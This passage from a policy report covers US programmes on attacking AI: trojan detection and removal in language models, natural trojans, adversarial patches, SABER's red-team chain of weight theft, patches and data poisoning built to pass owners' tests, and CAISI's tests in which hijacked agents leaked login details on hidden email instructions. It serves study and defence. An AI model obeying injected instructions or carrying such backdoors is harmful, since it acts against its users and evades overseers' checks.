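So weakening a trojan does not reliably hide it. The language-model result is also less certain, because with only 12 trojaned models, a few unusual ones can change a score a lot. For an attacker, the finding means that a detector's perfect leaderboard score is no reason to expect it to catch a trojan, but also that weakening a trojan may make it less reliable without making it harder to detect. For a buyer who relies on such a detector, the risk of a missed trojan is the greater concern.

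#### Linear probes

The same institute examined where a trojan shows up inside a language model. As a model reads text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers calculated the difference between the average activations for inputs that set off the trojan and the average for inputs that did not. This difference is a direction, and a linear probe measures how far a new input's activations lie along it.

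They tested trojans in 40 models. The best probe for each trojan had an average AUC of 0.998 when the test team had trained the planted response to come directly after the trigger, and 0.865 when the response could come at any later point. This difference in training predicted the probe's performance far better than the trigger's length or the number of training passes did. In most cases the signal reached full strength by about the fourth of the model's 32 layers.

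The experiment does not show that a varied position would help an attacker's trojan escape a first inspection. The researchers needed examples of inputs with the trigger to train each probe, so a probe can only detect a trojan that the defender already knows about. At a score of 0.865, the probe also still usually told the two kinds of input apart.

#### Removing a trojan

The program scored attempts to remove trojans by a measure called fidelity:

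share of the trojan's success removed × share of the model's accuracy kept

If a repair cuts a trigger's success rate from 90 to 30 percent and the model keeps 95 percent of its accuracy, fidelity is 0.67 × 0.95, or 0.63. SRI's best method scored above 0.9 on image classifiers. On language models, the best entry in a late 2024 copy of the leaderboard scored 0.52, and NIST's sample code scored 0.45. A trojan in a language model may therefore remain useful to an attacker even after the owner has found it and tried to remove it.

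### Natural trojans

The attacks described so far require the attacker to influence how the victim's model is trained or to find a trojan that somebody else planted. An attacker can avoid both requirements by using natural trojans, which arise in a model without anyone planting them. Anyone with a copy of a clean model can search it for natural trojans, using the same software that inspects models for planted ones.

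Researchers at Johns Hopkins APL first looked for clean models that detectors from at least half the teams had flagged as trojaned. They found 7 among the 50 clean test models in the first round and 22 among 216 in the ninth. In most rounds the share was between 4 and 14 percent. A false alarm is only a hint of a natural trojan, because the detector may be wrong.

They then attacked the traffic-sign classifiers from September 2022 directly. For both clean and trojaned models, they computed patches of three sizes and placed them either on the sign or in a corner of the picture. Large patches nearly always worked, probably because the model treated the patch as the main sign. Small patches in the corner typically worked less than 20 percent of the time. Small patches on the sign did better, but the most successful were on trojaned models. Plain black patches and random noise were much less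 effective than computed patterns.

The researchers rediscovered planted trojans with some of the patches they computed. They looked at small sign patches that worked more than 80 percent of the time on trojaned models. On sign classes with a planted trigger, 73 percent of these patches produced the same wrong label as the trigger, and most of them looked similar to it. Someone who has a model's weights can therefore find a planted trojan by accident.

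Reese and colleagues conclude that natural weaknesses are real but less severe than planted triggers, which worked almost every time. They still consider some of the natural weaknesses' success rates concerning. An army that wants to hide a truck might find a trigger good enough if it works half the time, even though that trigger would fail the program's admission test.

These are ordinary adversarial patches, which an attacker with a foreign model's weights could already make with GARD's tools. TrojAI mainly adds speed and breadth, since its scanners can search many pairs of classes without anyone specifying which ones to try. K-Arm reduced scanning time by 62 to 99 percent compared with two earlier methods by concentrating on the classes where the search was making progress.

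TrojAI's work on false alarms could also help an attacker. A tool called Ex-Ray compares a trigger with the ordinary differences between two classes. If a trigger makes the model confuse Alex with Brian by imitating Brian's nose, and the model already tells them apart by their noses, Ex-Ray classifies the trigger as natural. A defender discards natural triggers because nobody planted them, but an attacker could collect the ones Ex-Ray has already identified.

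#### A test on satellite images

The APL researchers also looked for natural trojans triggered by circumstances rather than patches. They fine-tuned a model on a public dataset of more than a million satellite images from over 200 countries. The model classified about 60 types of site, including military facilities, and was right 67 percent of the time. The researchers tested whether its mistakes depended on where and when a satellite took the picture. For each type of site, they compared the error rate p among n images inside a window, such as one hour of the day, with the error rate p′ among n′ images outside it.

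score = (p − p′) / √( p\*(1 − p\*)(1/n + 1/n′) )

Here p\* is the error rate for both groups combined. A score near zero means no clear difference, and a large negative score means the model makes fewer mistakes inside the window. For military facilities, the score was −14.3 for images taken between 8 and 9 o'clock and −15.5 for images from map zones between 30 and 60 degrees east, which include much of the Middle East and part of Russia.

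These scores show that the differences are almost certainly real, but not that they are large. If the error rates were 33 and 30 percent, the score would be 0.46 with 100 images in each group and 4.6 with 10,000. An army also cannot move its bases to another longitude to confuse a classifier, and it has limited control over when a satellite passes.

The researchers' hypothetical example is more practical. A model may learn to associate soccer fields with schools, and a military could then build a soccer field on a base to make the model mistake it for a school. The military would need a good guess about what the model had learned, but not the model's weights or access to its training. The researchers did not test whether adding a soccer field works. They were worried about an opponent deceiving American image analysis, but the same reasoning applies to a foreign state's image analysis.

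There is even less evidence for language models. The program's study of natural trojans in them ended up examining models with planted trojans and left natural ones to future work. It found that trojaned models give unusual attention to their triggers.

### Why the results may not carry over

The limits Reese and colleagues give for defenders mostly apply to attackers too. Detectors that worked on images often failed on text, and teams had to do substantial work for each new type of model. Many detectors were very sensitive to details such as the learning rate used in training. An agency that obtained an unfamiliar foreign model would have the same trouble, and would probably lack a large set of similar models for retraining the detectors.

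Most of the program's trojans were also simple. The program did not cover audio and did little work on models that reason at length or act as agents. Its largest language models were small even when it ended. The results are therefore better evidence about compact vision models, the kind that might run on a drone, than about leading language models.

### Who has used TrojAI's work

Reese and colleagues report that researchers around the world used the datasets to develop new methods, and they call the datasets a standard in AI safety research. They name no foreign institution and give no count. Their account is enough to conclude that people abroad used TrojAI's outputs, but not to tell whether any of them worked for a military. NIST distributes the leftover models through a shared Google Drive folder, so the public has no record of who has downloaded them.

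In the United States, TrojAI's performers used its models most. The Purdue team tested BAIT on 125 language models, 12 of them from TrojAI. Performers published some of their detection code. Reese and colleagues expect other DARPA and IARPA programs to continue the work.

Researchers have also used TrojAI's methods outside the test bed, on models from public repositories where developers from many countries share their work. They found no coordinated attack on widely used AI systems. The check was defensive, and there is no public record of whether anyone found natural triggers in a foreign model or kept them.

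## Tests of these attacks on military systems, 2020 to 2026

Most of the success rates in GARD's and TrojAI's research come from image files, simulations and models that nobody uses in combat. The public evidence on whether such attacks work on fielded systems comes from two older studies and reports from the war in Ukraine. SABER, a DARPA program that opened in 2025 to test such attacks on military vehicles, has not made any results public.

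### Early tests with aircraft and a Jeep

The two older studies are outdated as a guide to how strong an attack can be, because both detectors and attack methods have changed since then. Their results on distance and patch size should stay valid longer, since no attack can use a pattern too small for the camera to see.

In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020), Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues tried to use patches to hide aircraft on the ground from a drone's detection software. Most of them worked at TNO, a Dutch research institute, and two worked at the Dutch defense ministry. In their scenario, software scans the drone's footage and passes only its detections to a human operator, so the operator never sees a plane the software misses, even though the patch on it would be obvious to anyone who looked.

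The researchers had white-box access to YOLOv2, a public detector trained on overhead images. Each patch took about 30 hours to compute on one graphics card. They pasted the patches into about 850 test images and compared their effect with that of random noise patches, because covering part of a plane with anything makes it harder to detect. The table shows the detector's average precision, where 100 means it found everything it had found in the unaltered images.

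| Patch | Random noise | Computed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Large, on the plane | 52.3 | 5.6 |
| Small, on the plane | 94.0 | 37.8 |
| Large, beside the plane | 99.0 | 83.3 |

The small patch is the most impressive because it covered only 1 percent of the box around the plane, and noise of the same size had almost no effect. A less colorful version was much less effective, so a patch that is harder for people to notice may also be worse at fooling software.

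Nobody put a printed patch on a real aircraft. Adhikari and colleagues expected a printed patch to work about as well, because they had varied the rotation, contrast and noise while computing the pattern. The APRICOT patches give reason to doubt this, because they worked far less often once printed.

A defender can also look for the patch instead of the plane. In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, Van Etten (2022) trained a detector to find ten existing patches, including some from the Dutch study, in satellite images. The detector scored 0.999 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms. Van Etten then made 24 new patches, most of them semi-transparent, to hide vehicles in drone images. They lowered the vehicle detector's average score from 0.55 to 0.38, but a patch detector scored 0.68, so most of the patches were easier to find than the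 vehicles. The patch detector scored only 0.13 and 0.12 on two black-and-white patches, probably because they looked unlike the patches it was trained on. These tests were also digital.

#### RAND's field test

Researchers at RAND, a US policy research organization, tested printed patches outdoors. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) imagined the Pentagon using AI to search for a valuable enemy asset and asked how the enemy could hide it.

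They first measured how much the attacker needs to know. They used the fast gradient sign method, from 2014, to attack a small CIFAR-10 image classifier that was right 73 percent of the time.

| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| The training data and the network's design | 10% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
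| Neither | 18% |

The attack lost only ten points when the attacker knew nothing about the target network. But even that attacker built the same general kind of network for the same simple task. Someone imitating a foreign targeting system would have to guess much more, including what the system can recognize and which sensors it uses. When the researchers blurred the attacker's training images to imitate a different camera, the attack lost two more points.

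In the field test, a drone filmed a Jeep Wrangler from up to 400 feet as it drove through dense foliage and open desert. The researchers attached patches to the Jeep or laid them along its route. They had white-box access to three detectors, and when they added the patches digitally, detection rates fell to nearly zero. The printed patches worked only up to a height of about 100 feet. Even then, the detectors still detected the Jeep, but in the published examples they marked it as two objects instead of one.

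The height limit comes mostly from geometry. If a patch one foot wide works at 100 feet, the same camera at 25,000 feet needs a patch 250 feet wide. A longer lens would reduce that size, but the attacker does not choose the enemy's lens. Zhang and colleagues concluded that hiding from distant surveillance aircraft could take patches at least the size of football fields, which would only suit targets that seldom move. An attack drone closing in on a truck is a different case because it ends its flight well below 100 feet, and the RAND study did not test it.

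Video makes hiding harder still. Suppose a patch fools the detector in 99 percent of frames and the camera records 30 frames a second.

average time between detections = 1 / (30 × 0.01) = 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues thought this would be enough for software to track the vehicle. Their estimate is probably too favorable to the defender. Neighboring frames look alike, so the detections would tend to come in clusters with longer gaps between them.

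Crude attacks often worked better than mathematical ones. A speaker-identification system correctly identified the speaker in 82 percent of Mandarin recordings. Its accuracy fell to 70 percent under an attack that adds carefully computed, almost inaudible noise, to 56 percent with ordinary static, and to 32 percent when the researchers lowered the recordings' sampling rate. The computed-noise attack was designed for transcription software, which put it at a slight disadvantage. In simulated radar images, foot-wide metal reflectors on vehicles cut a detector's average precision from 57 to 32, but retraining brought it back to 56.

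Combining sensors helps the defender because a printed patch has no effect on radar, but Zhang and colleagues warned against deciding by a simple vote among the sensors. They cited the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, the car's software reclassified her at least six times and discarded her past movements each time. An attacker may therefore be able to succeed by making the sensors disagree, without blinding all of them.

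Zhang and colleagues judged that attacks meant to hide objects posed less risk to the Pentagon than academic papers implied. The obstacles that lower this risk would also hinder the United States if it were the attacker. The study left out decoys and attacks through computer networks, so its conclusion does not extend to them.

### Tires and zebra stripes in the war in Ukraine

In 2023, satellite images showed Russian bombers with tires laid on their wings. Some observers thought the tires were shields, while others thought they were meant to confuse missiles that compare a camera's view with a stored image of the target. The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack* described them as a cheap improvisation of unknown effectiveness.

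In 2024, Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, supported the image-matching explanation. According to Business Insider, Moore said that "a lot of computer vision models" have trouble identifying a plane with tires on its wings. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* treated this as confirmation, but the remark shows only what a senior American technologist thought the tires were for, not that any missile missed because of them. Image matching does not require machine learning, and nothing suggests that anyone computed where the tires should go.

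In a more recent example, Russian supply trucks painted with black-and-white stripes or swirling patterns began to appear in photographs in late May 2026, while Ukraine was expanding its drone strikes on supply routes far behind the front, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026). Pro-Russian bloggers said the paint was meant to deceive drones' automatic tracking. James Patton Rogers, a drone warfare expert at Cornell University, also thought it was almost certainly meant to complicate drone targeting, according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026).

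The paint could work without any adversarial machine learning. In the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas explained that a striped truck no longer looks like the pictures a classifier learned from. The painter only has to make the truck unfamiliar, and doesn't need to search, as a patch attacker does, for a pattern that exploits a particular model. Humphreys expected any one paint scheme to stop working once developers retrained the classifier on thousands of images of painted vehicles.

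There is little sign that the zebra stripes on Russian trucks worked, even at first. A Ukrainian officer said they would not stop his side from burning the trucks, according to United24 Media, though Ukraine has an obvious interest in saying so. A Russian military channel's doubts carry more weight. According to Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"* (2026), the channel thought the stripes unlikely to affect the algorithms in current attack drones. A comment in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) pointed out that a drone may also combine its ordinary camera with a thermal one, which would detect a truck's heat.

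No public account links the patterns painted on the trucks to GARD, TrojAI or any computed attack. Navies used similar "dazzle" paint in the First World War, and the mix of stripes and swirls suggests that the painters were not following one optimized design. The trucks are good evidence that an army thinks it is worth trying to confuse enemy AI. To show that the paint works, researchers would have to compare how often the same drones find painted and plain trucks in similar conditions.

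### SABER's premise

DARPA opened SABER in March 2025 under program manager Nathaniel Bastian, an Army lieutenant colonel. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian (2025) told applicants that attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". DARPA's call for proposals (2025), which has the same title, describes earlier results as an upper bound on what such attacks can do and leaves open whether they would reach that bound in practice.

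A year after DARPA said it had handed some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's AI office, it was telling contractors that nobody knew whether these attacks worked on the battlefield. The public record fits that statement. RAND tested its patches outdoors, but against research detection models, and the Russian trucks are in a real war but carry no known adversarial pattern. DARPA's statement also counts against the idea that GARD had already produced working weapons. A secret demonstration is possible, but DARPA's statement to contractors would then be odd.

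### How the red team attacks a vehicle

SABER's red team combines four kinds of technique: physical, adversarial-AI, cyber and electronic warfare. Bastian said that nobody had yet joined all four in one attack. The reason for doing so is that a mathematical attack is useless until something carries it into the target. Examples in the call suggest how an attack on a self-driving ground vehicle might go:

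1. Cyber specialists break into the vehicle's computers and copy the weights of the model that interprets its surroundings.
2. Adversarial-AI specialists use the weights to compute a patch that should work in changing light and from different angles.
3. Physical specialists print the patch on glare-resistant material and put it where the vehicle will see it.
4. Electronic warfare specialists send out signals that disturb another sensor, which might otherwise contradict the camera.

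To poison the model, the team could instead break into the data store that the vehicle's owners use for retraining and alter the data so that the model fails in one kind of terrain but still does well on test ranges. The owners' tests would then miss the problem. DARPA planned to test poisoned data but did not promise that the owners would train on it.

The attack must work through the AI, for example by tampering with the model so that it steers badly, rather than by taking over the steering directly.

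According to the call, the red team gets no passwords, preinstalled backdoors or model weights before an attack. Yet DARPA also told applicants that it would experiment with four levels of access: white-box, gray-box (partial knowledge), black-box and hidden-box (presumably without even the ability to query the model). Both statements could be true if the team starts with none of these and DARPA then releases information in stages to see how much it helps.

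SABER has two exercises. The dates below assume that its 24 months began on February 1, 2026, when the first known contract took effect.

| | Ground vehicle | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Likely sensors | Ordinary and thermal cameras, GPS, lidar, radar | Ordinary camera, perhaps a thermal one |
| Red team's aim | Lower the average speed | Make reconnaissance or strike missions fail |
| Program months | 5 to 13 | 14 to 22 |
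| Estimated dates | June 2026 to February 2027 | March to November 2027 |

DARPA told applicants they must consider effects on several sensors. The ground vehicle is therefore harder to fool than any detector in the Dutch or RAND patch tests, all of which relied on one camera. The drone may be easier to fool because it has fewer sensors whose readings could conflict.

Each exercise has four experiments of about a week each. In the first, the government team sets a baseline using only existing tools. If the team uses the kind of attack software that GARD helped to build, and DARPA releases the result, that experiment could be the most direct test of such software yet.

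The red team's score combines damage, time and cost:

effectiveness = 1 / (a × P + b × T + c × C)

P is the share of its normal performance that the vehicle keeps under attack. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled from 0 to 1, and the weights a, b and c add up to 1. DARPA wants the score to rise by 10, 20 and then 40 percent over the baseline.

Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the first attack leaves the vehicle at 80 percent of its normal speed, with T and C both at 0.5. The score is 1 / 0.65, or 1.54, and the final target is 2.15. The team can reach the target by slowing the vehicle to 43 percent for the same time and cost, or by leaving the speed at 80 percent and cutting T and C to about 0.13 each. SABER could therefore meet its target without making attacks any more damaging. That would still matter to an army, because cost and difficulty were among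 the main obstacles in the RAND study.

### Awards, schedule and secrecy

The three public awards total about $12.6 million. BAE Systems has a contract worth up to $3.9 million that runs from February 2026 to the end of January 2028, according to the contracts database HigherGov (2026), which lists 51 bids. Lockheed Martin's research laboratory in New Jersey has a $4.7 million contract, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*. On May 4, 2026, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a $4 million contract to lead work on physical-world attacks, with Scientific Systems Company as a partner.

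SABER seems to have started about three months later than DARPA's planned date of November 2025. If the estimated dates are right, the red team had completed three of its four ground-vehicle experiments by early December 2026. DARPA's program page, *SABER*, lists neither contractors nor results. It is also unclear which of these three companies, if any, is combining everyone's techniques into the single toolkit DARPA ordered.

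SABER has much stricter secrecy rules than GARD, which foreign organizations could join and whose teams DARPA expected to publish freely. SABER is closed to foreign organizations, its lead contractors must be able to handle information classified as secret, and nobody may publish results without DARPA's permission. DARPA gives the guide to what is classified only to eligible organizations that request it. DARPA said it expected SABER's work to reveal the performance of military systems or critical manufacturing technologies. GARD's call for proposals had made an exception to open publication for such work.

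Because of this secrecy, the US government would be the first to benefit from any spillover from SABER, whereas GARD's code was public. Outsiders may also never learn whether SABER's attacks worked. A failed attack would interest an enemy as much as a successful one, because it would show which American vehicles are hard to fool.

DARPA named the Pentagon's operational test office, an Army office for simulation and training, and US Cyber Command among the organizations it hoped would take over SABER's output. Bastian also mentioned the National Security Agency as a partner, according to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. Cyber Command attacks foreign networks and the NSA spies on them, so their involvement creates a route from testing to offense. But both also defend American networks, which would explain their interest.

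### Traces of GARD and TrojAI

The clearest trace of GARD in SABER's public documents is on a slide about gaps in military red-teaming. Bastian wrote there that no adequate techniques and tools existed, next to images credited to the web pages of ART and Microsoft's Counterfit. So DARPA knew about ART, and apparently did not consider it enough for testing a vehicle in the field. The slide does not show that SABER uses ART, but a contractor could easily use it, since the license allows it and the first experiment depends on existing tools.

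Kitware's announcement does not mention GARD or TrojAI. Military & Aerospace Electronics' report on the BAE contract, *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026), does not mention them either.

People from the earlier programs are more likely to be on the government team. DARPA said the team might include university-affiliated research centers, federally funded research centers and national laboratories. Johns Hopkins APL, the Software Engineering Institute and Sandia are institutions of these kinds, and all three helped test TrojAI's detectors. DARPA's public documents do not name the team's members, so their involvement is a guess.

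### Is a red team's kit an offensive kit?

Much of what DARPA wanted from SABER would be useful in a weapon. It sought attacks that work against a variety of systems with little knowledge of the target, and planned to test how easy they are to detect. It told applicants that it was "not interested in defense", although the red team would share what it learned with the vehicles' owners. Bastian's goal was a software agent that takes information about a target and recommends which techniques to use, which would also reduce the skill an attacker needs.

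An applicant asked DARPA whether a proposal could include ways to attack "adversarial AI Enabled UAS", meaning drones, and DARPA replied that this was "certainly within scope". The phrase most naturally means an enemy's drones, but in a red-team program it could also mean the drones that the team faces in the exercise. DARPA's other documents describe only tests of American systems, so the reply is weak evidence that DARPA planned to attack foreign ones. It is better evidence that DARPA did not mind if a technique could be used both to test American systems and to attack foreign ones.

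One counterargument is that a red team on a test range gets help that no enemy would give it. DARPA tells the team something about the vehicle in advance, and the team can return to the same vehicle four times in nine months, using what it learned from the previous attempt. Bastian argued that tactics developed on the ground vehicle and the drone should carry over to new systems, because the two differ in viewpoint, sensors and movement. But two vehicles are a small sample, and both are American.

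The red team's kit is also narrower than what an army would use. A commander who wants an enemy drone to fail does not care whether its AI caused the failure, and may prefer to jam it or shoot it down. The kit is offensive in that its techniques work the same way whoever owns the target, but it is not ready to use against another country.

### What would still be missing against a foreign system

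The first gap is the attacker's knowledge of the target model. RAND's small experiment suggests that an attack developed on a close substitute is nearly as effective as one developed on the model itself, so the main difficulty is obtaining a close substitute. A model taken from a captured drone may be out of date after the next software update, and an attacker with neither a captured model nor a public one to start from has to guess what the target model is like.

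The access an attacker needs depends on the method. To use a patch, an army needs only a surface that the enemy's camera will see, such as the roof of its own truck. Poisoning requires a way into the other side's training data, which is mainly a hacking problem. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) says that for an attacker who already has access, cyber attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical ones. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) likewise calls strong cyber defense the first line of defense against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks. But an intruder with access to the system can often do something more destructive than tamper with the AI, as Zhang and colleagues pointed out. The best reason to tamper with the AI instead is that the owner may take longer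 to notice.

It is harder to prove that an attack works in war than on a test range, where testers can measure a vehicle's speed with and without the attack. If an enemy drone flies past a painted truck, the crew cannot tell whether the paint worked, the pilot was looking elsewhere or the radio link failed. A commander would take a risk by relying on a painted patch instead of a net or a jammer. Proof also goes out of date. Zhang and colleagues expected that a model's owner who spots an attack could often easily retrain the model against that example. They estimated that a fix would take days to weeks to develop and hours to send out as a software update.

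A red team's legal authority covers only the systems it has permission to attack. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) cites NIST's definition of a red team as people "authorized and organized" to imitate an enemy's attack. Permission to break into an American test vehicle doesn't cover a foreign manufacturer's network. An army needs no such permission to paint camouflage on its own trucks, because the laws of war allow it. Stealing a model's weights or poisoning its training data would need separate government approval, especially in peacetime, and SABER's public documents don't provide it.

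## Government plans to attack or probe rival states' AI, 2024 to 2026

SABER's red team has permission to attack only American test vehicles. Some people in Washington also want the Pentagon to look for weaknesses in other countries' AI, and in July 2026 the House of Representatives passed a defense bill with an amendment that would require this. US government testers have measured how easily Chinese language models can be manipulated. The officials and lawmakers behind these plans don't mention GARD or TrojAI, so any link to those programs would have to be through shared offices, people or tools.

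### What officials mean by counter-AI

In *Battle Looming Between AI and Counter-AI, Says Official*, Vergun reports that Jude Sunderbruch, executive director of the Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center, told a Google conference that a battle between AI and counter-AI was coming. The rest of his remarks suggest he did not mean a plan to attack enemy models. He expected the battle to raise the question "What is the truth in front of us?", which fits forged images and the tools that detect them better than adversarial patches on trucks. He also expected the department to use AI to look for vulnerabilities, but his example was "testing our systems", meaning those of the government and its contractors.

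In an essay for The Cipher Brief, a former CIA official who led the agency's digital transformation calls for a counter-AI strategy with defensive, offensive and strategic parts. The offensive part consists of red teams that test AI systems with the techniques a real attacker would use, which most security specialists would call defense. The writer wants more funding for counter-AI research, particularly for defenses that can adapt as attacks change, but argues that money alone will not solve the problem while AI developers and security staff work apart.

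The former official describes an attack that an army might want to copy, in which an enemy puts a pattern on its vehicles so that a military drone classifies them as civilian infrastructure. The essay presents this as a danger to American drones. It makes the attack sound easier than it was in RAND's field test, where printed patches stopped working above about 100 feet. The former official also believes that attackers have exploited some weaknesses of this general kind, but names no case.

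Neither speaker was as direct as the Defense Science Board, which advised the Pentagon in 2020 to prepare to exploit weaknesses in adversaries' systems. Counting uses of "offensive" or "counter-AI" in speeches therefore overstates how many officials want to attack foreign AI.

### The Harrigan amendment

The clearest statement of an offensive aim comes from Congress. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026), dated June 16, would give new duties to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), who heads the Pentagon's AI office. Harrigan, a Republican representative from North Carolina, proposed it for the annual defense bill, which sets military policy and authorizes spending.

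Much of the text is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Harrigan defines as AI that matches or exceeds human experts across a wide variety of fields. The CDAO would run war games about AGI, draw up plans for a crisis, and consider whether the Pentagon should build its own AGI in a secure facility. Two other provisions directly concern attacks against foreign AI.

Under one of them, the CDAO would set up a group of analysts to follow military and intelligence uses of advanced AI in China and other adversary states. The group would work with the CIA, the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency. It would have to "identify vulnerabilities in adversary artificial intelligence systems that could be exploited" to keep the US military's advantage. It would also keep a classified database of Chinese military AI programs, including key people, institutional relationships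 and the suppliers they depend on.

The other provision orders a classified research program on countermeasures against adversaries' military AI. The CDAO would run it in coordination with the director of DARPA and the Pentagon's research chief. The program would cover four kinds of target:

- autonomous weapons
- cyber operations directed by AI
- intelligence collection that uses AI
- command systems that use AI

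Harrigan does not define "countermeasure", which could mean a printed patch that blinds a drone's detector, a jammer, a decoy or a better missile. The term "vulnerabilities" is just as broad, since a shortage of foreign chips is also a vulnerability. The analysts would have to identify weaknesses and recommend countermeasures, but the text does not authorize them to attack anything. A military unit that wanted to use their findings would still need its own orders and legal authority.

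Harrigan's amendment also specifies no amount for the countermeasures program, although other House members attached sums to their amendments, such as $4.3 million for neutron detectors. The CDAO would have to pay for the program from existing funds or ask for more.

In the previous year's defense act, Congress had already told senior Pentagon leaders to track progress toward AGI at home and among adversaries, according to ARI, an advocacy group that says it helped shape the provision. Harrigan's proposal goes beyond tracking foreign AI to looking for ways to make it fail.

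#### What the House adopted

The House adopted the amendment, number 153, by voice vote as part of a package, according to *H.R. 8800*, the House Republican Cloakroom's running list of amendments. It very probably adopted Harrigan's June text unchanged, because the House Rules Committee, which decides what members may vote on, marked many amendments as revised but not this one.

The package held 54 amendments, on subjects from helmets for babies with flattened skulls to a land exchange in Arkansas. The rules allowed up to 40 minutes of debate on the whole package.

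40 minutes × 60 / 54 amendments = 44 seconds each

The one-line summary that members saw was also mild. It mentioned tracking Chinese AI and having a strategy to counter adversaries' AI, but not the exploitable vulnerabilities or the classified program. Judging by the vote, nobody in the House objected strongly enough to force a separate debate, but that is poor evidence that most members wanted the Pentagon to attack foreign AI, or knew that the question had come up.

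The House then passed the whole bill by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In the Senate, a motion to begin debate had failed on July 14 by 50 votes to 46. Democrats opposed it because of President Trump's military actions involving Iran and the size of the budget, according to MeriTalk, so the delay was unrelated to AI. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with a Senate committee's version. At that point only the House had passed the amendment, so it was not law. Negotiators from the two chambers can rewrite or drop such a provision.

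Section 1501 of the same bill would set up a defensive Pentagon program to report, track, analyze and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to a summary from the House Armed Services Committee. The program would cover the department's own AI, but its records could also help an attacker find weaknesses in foreign systems built on the same public models.

#### A possible route from GARD

Harrigan's amendment does not mention GARD, TrojAI or anything they produced, but the offices involved suggest a connection. By 2024, DARPA had handed some of GARD's tools to the CDAO's office, which also worked with IBM on HEART, the military edition of GARD's attack library. DARPA ran GARD and now runs SABER. If the amendment became law, the people in charge of finding weaknesses in Chinese military AI would already have attack software that GARD helped pay for.

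The analysts could also supply knowledge that the software lacks about the model inside a foreign system. If the classified database recorded that a certain drone used a lightly modified public detector, testers could download that detector and develop an adversarial patch on it, which might also fool the drone's version.

This route is plausible, but no document shows anyone planning to take it. GARD's attacks suit only some of the four targets. They might work on an autonomous weapon's camera, but an AI that directs cyber operations probably processes text and code, which GARD did not cover. TrojAI's researchers studied language models, but only small ones with simple planted trojans.

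### Tests of Chinese language models

The US government has already looked for flaws in Chinese AI and published its findings. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced models and is part of NIST, which also ran TrojAI's competition. In a July 2025 plan, the White House told CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models. That September, CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks.

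Most of the benchmarks measured ability, but two kinds of test measured how well the models resisted attack. One used jailbreaks, in which a user words a request so that the model answers something it was trained to refuse. CAISI gave the models openly malicious requests together with a common jailbreaking technique. DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94 percent of them, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

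In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads for its user, such as emails or web pages. An agent asked to summarize an inbox might find a message telling it to send the user's password to a stranger. In CAISI's tests, agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and gave away login details in a simulated environment.

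Hijacking is far more relevant to attacks between states than jailbreaking. Someone who jailbreaks a downloaded copy of DeepSeek gets harmful answers from their own copy, and no foreign government loses anything. To jailbreak a ministry's system, an attacker would first need a way to type into it. A hijacker only has to put text where the ministry's agent will read it, which may just take sending an email or editing a public web page.

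These results come from models that DeepSeek has since replaced, so the percentages are weak evidence about its current models. CAISI later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, but focused mainly on capabilities and political censorship.

#### Where the methods came from

The hijacking tests draw on academic work on language models. In January 2025, CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, published a study that used AgentDojo, a collection of simulated tasks and attacks from researchers at ETH Zurich. To check whether AgentDojo's standard attacks were strong enough for a fair test, the institute worked with a British government red team to write better ones. On an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest standard attack succeeded 11 percent of the time and the strongest new one 81 percent.

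GARD's evaluators had faced the same problem with images, because a weak attack makes a model look safe. The January study shares that reasoning but does not build on ART or on TrojAI's models, and the technique of hiding an instruction in an email did not come from the technique of putting a patch on a road sign.

The institute also repeated each attack 25 times, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. The average success rate rose from 57 to 80 percent. If each attempt had been an independent draw with a 57 percent chance, at least one success would have been practically certain:

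1 − 0.43^25 ≈ 1

The rate stopped at 80 percent because the agent almost never carried out some malicious tasks but readily carried out others. An attacker who can try repeatedly would therefore do better to change the task than to resend the same message.

### Publishing a weakness and exploiting it

CAISI published its finding that DeepSeek's models were easy to hijack. An agency that wanted to exploit the weakness would have kept it secret, because DeepSeek can now train its next model to resist hijacking. Customers can also switch to another supplier, as the US government presumably wants.

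An attacker can still learn from publication which family of models is worth the effort. Because DeepSeek releases its weights, a fix in the newest version does not reach copies already downloaded. A foreign army that adapted R1-0528 for its own use and never updated it would keep the flaw, and perhaps make it worse, since further training can weaken a model's safeguards.

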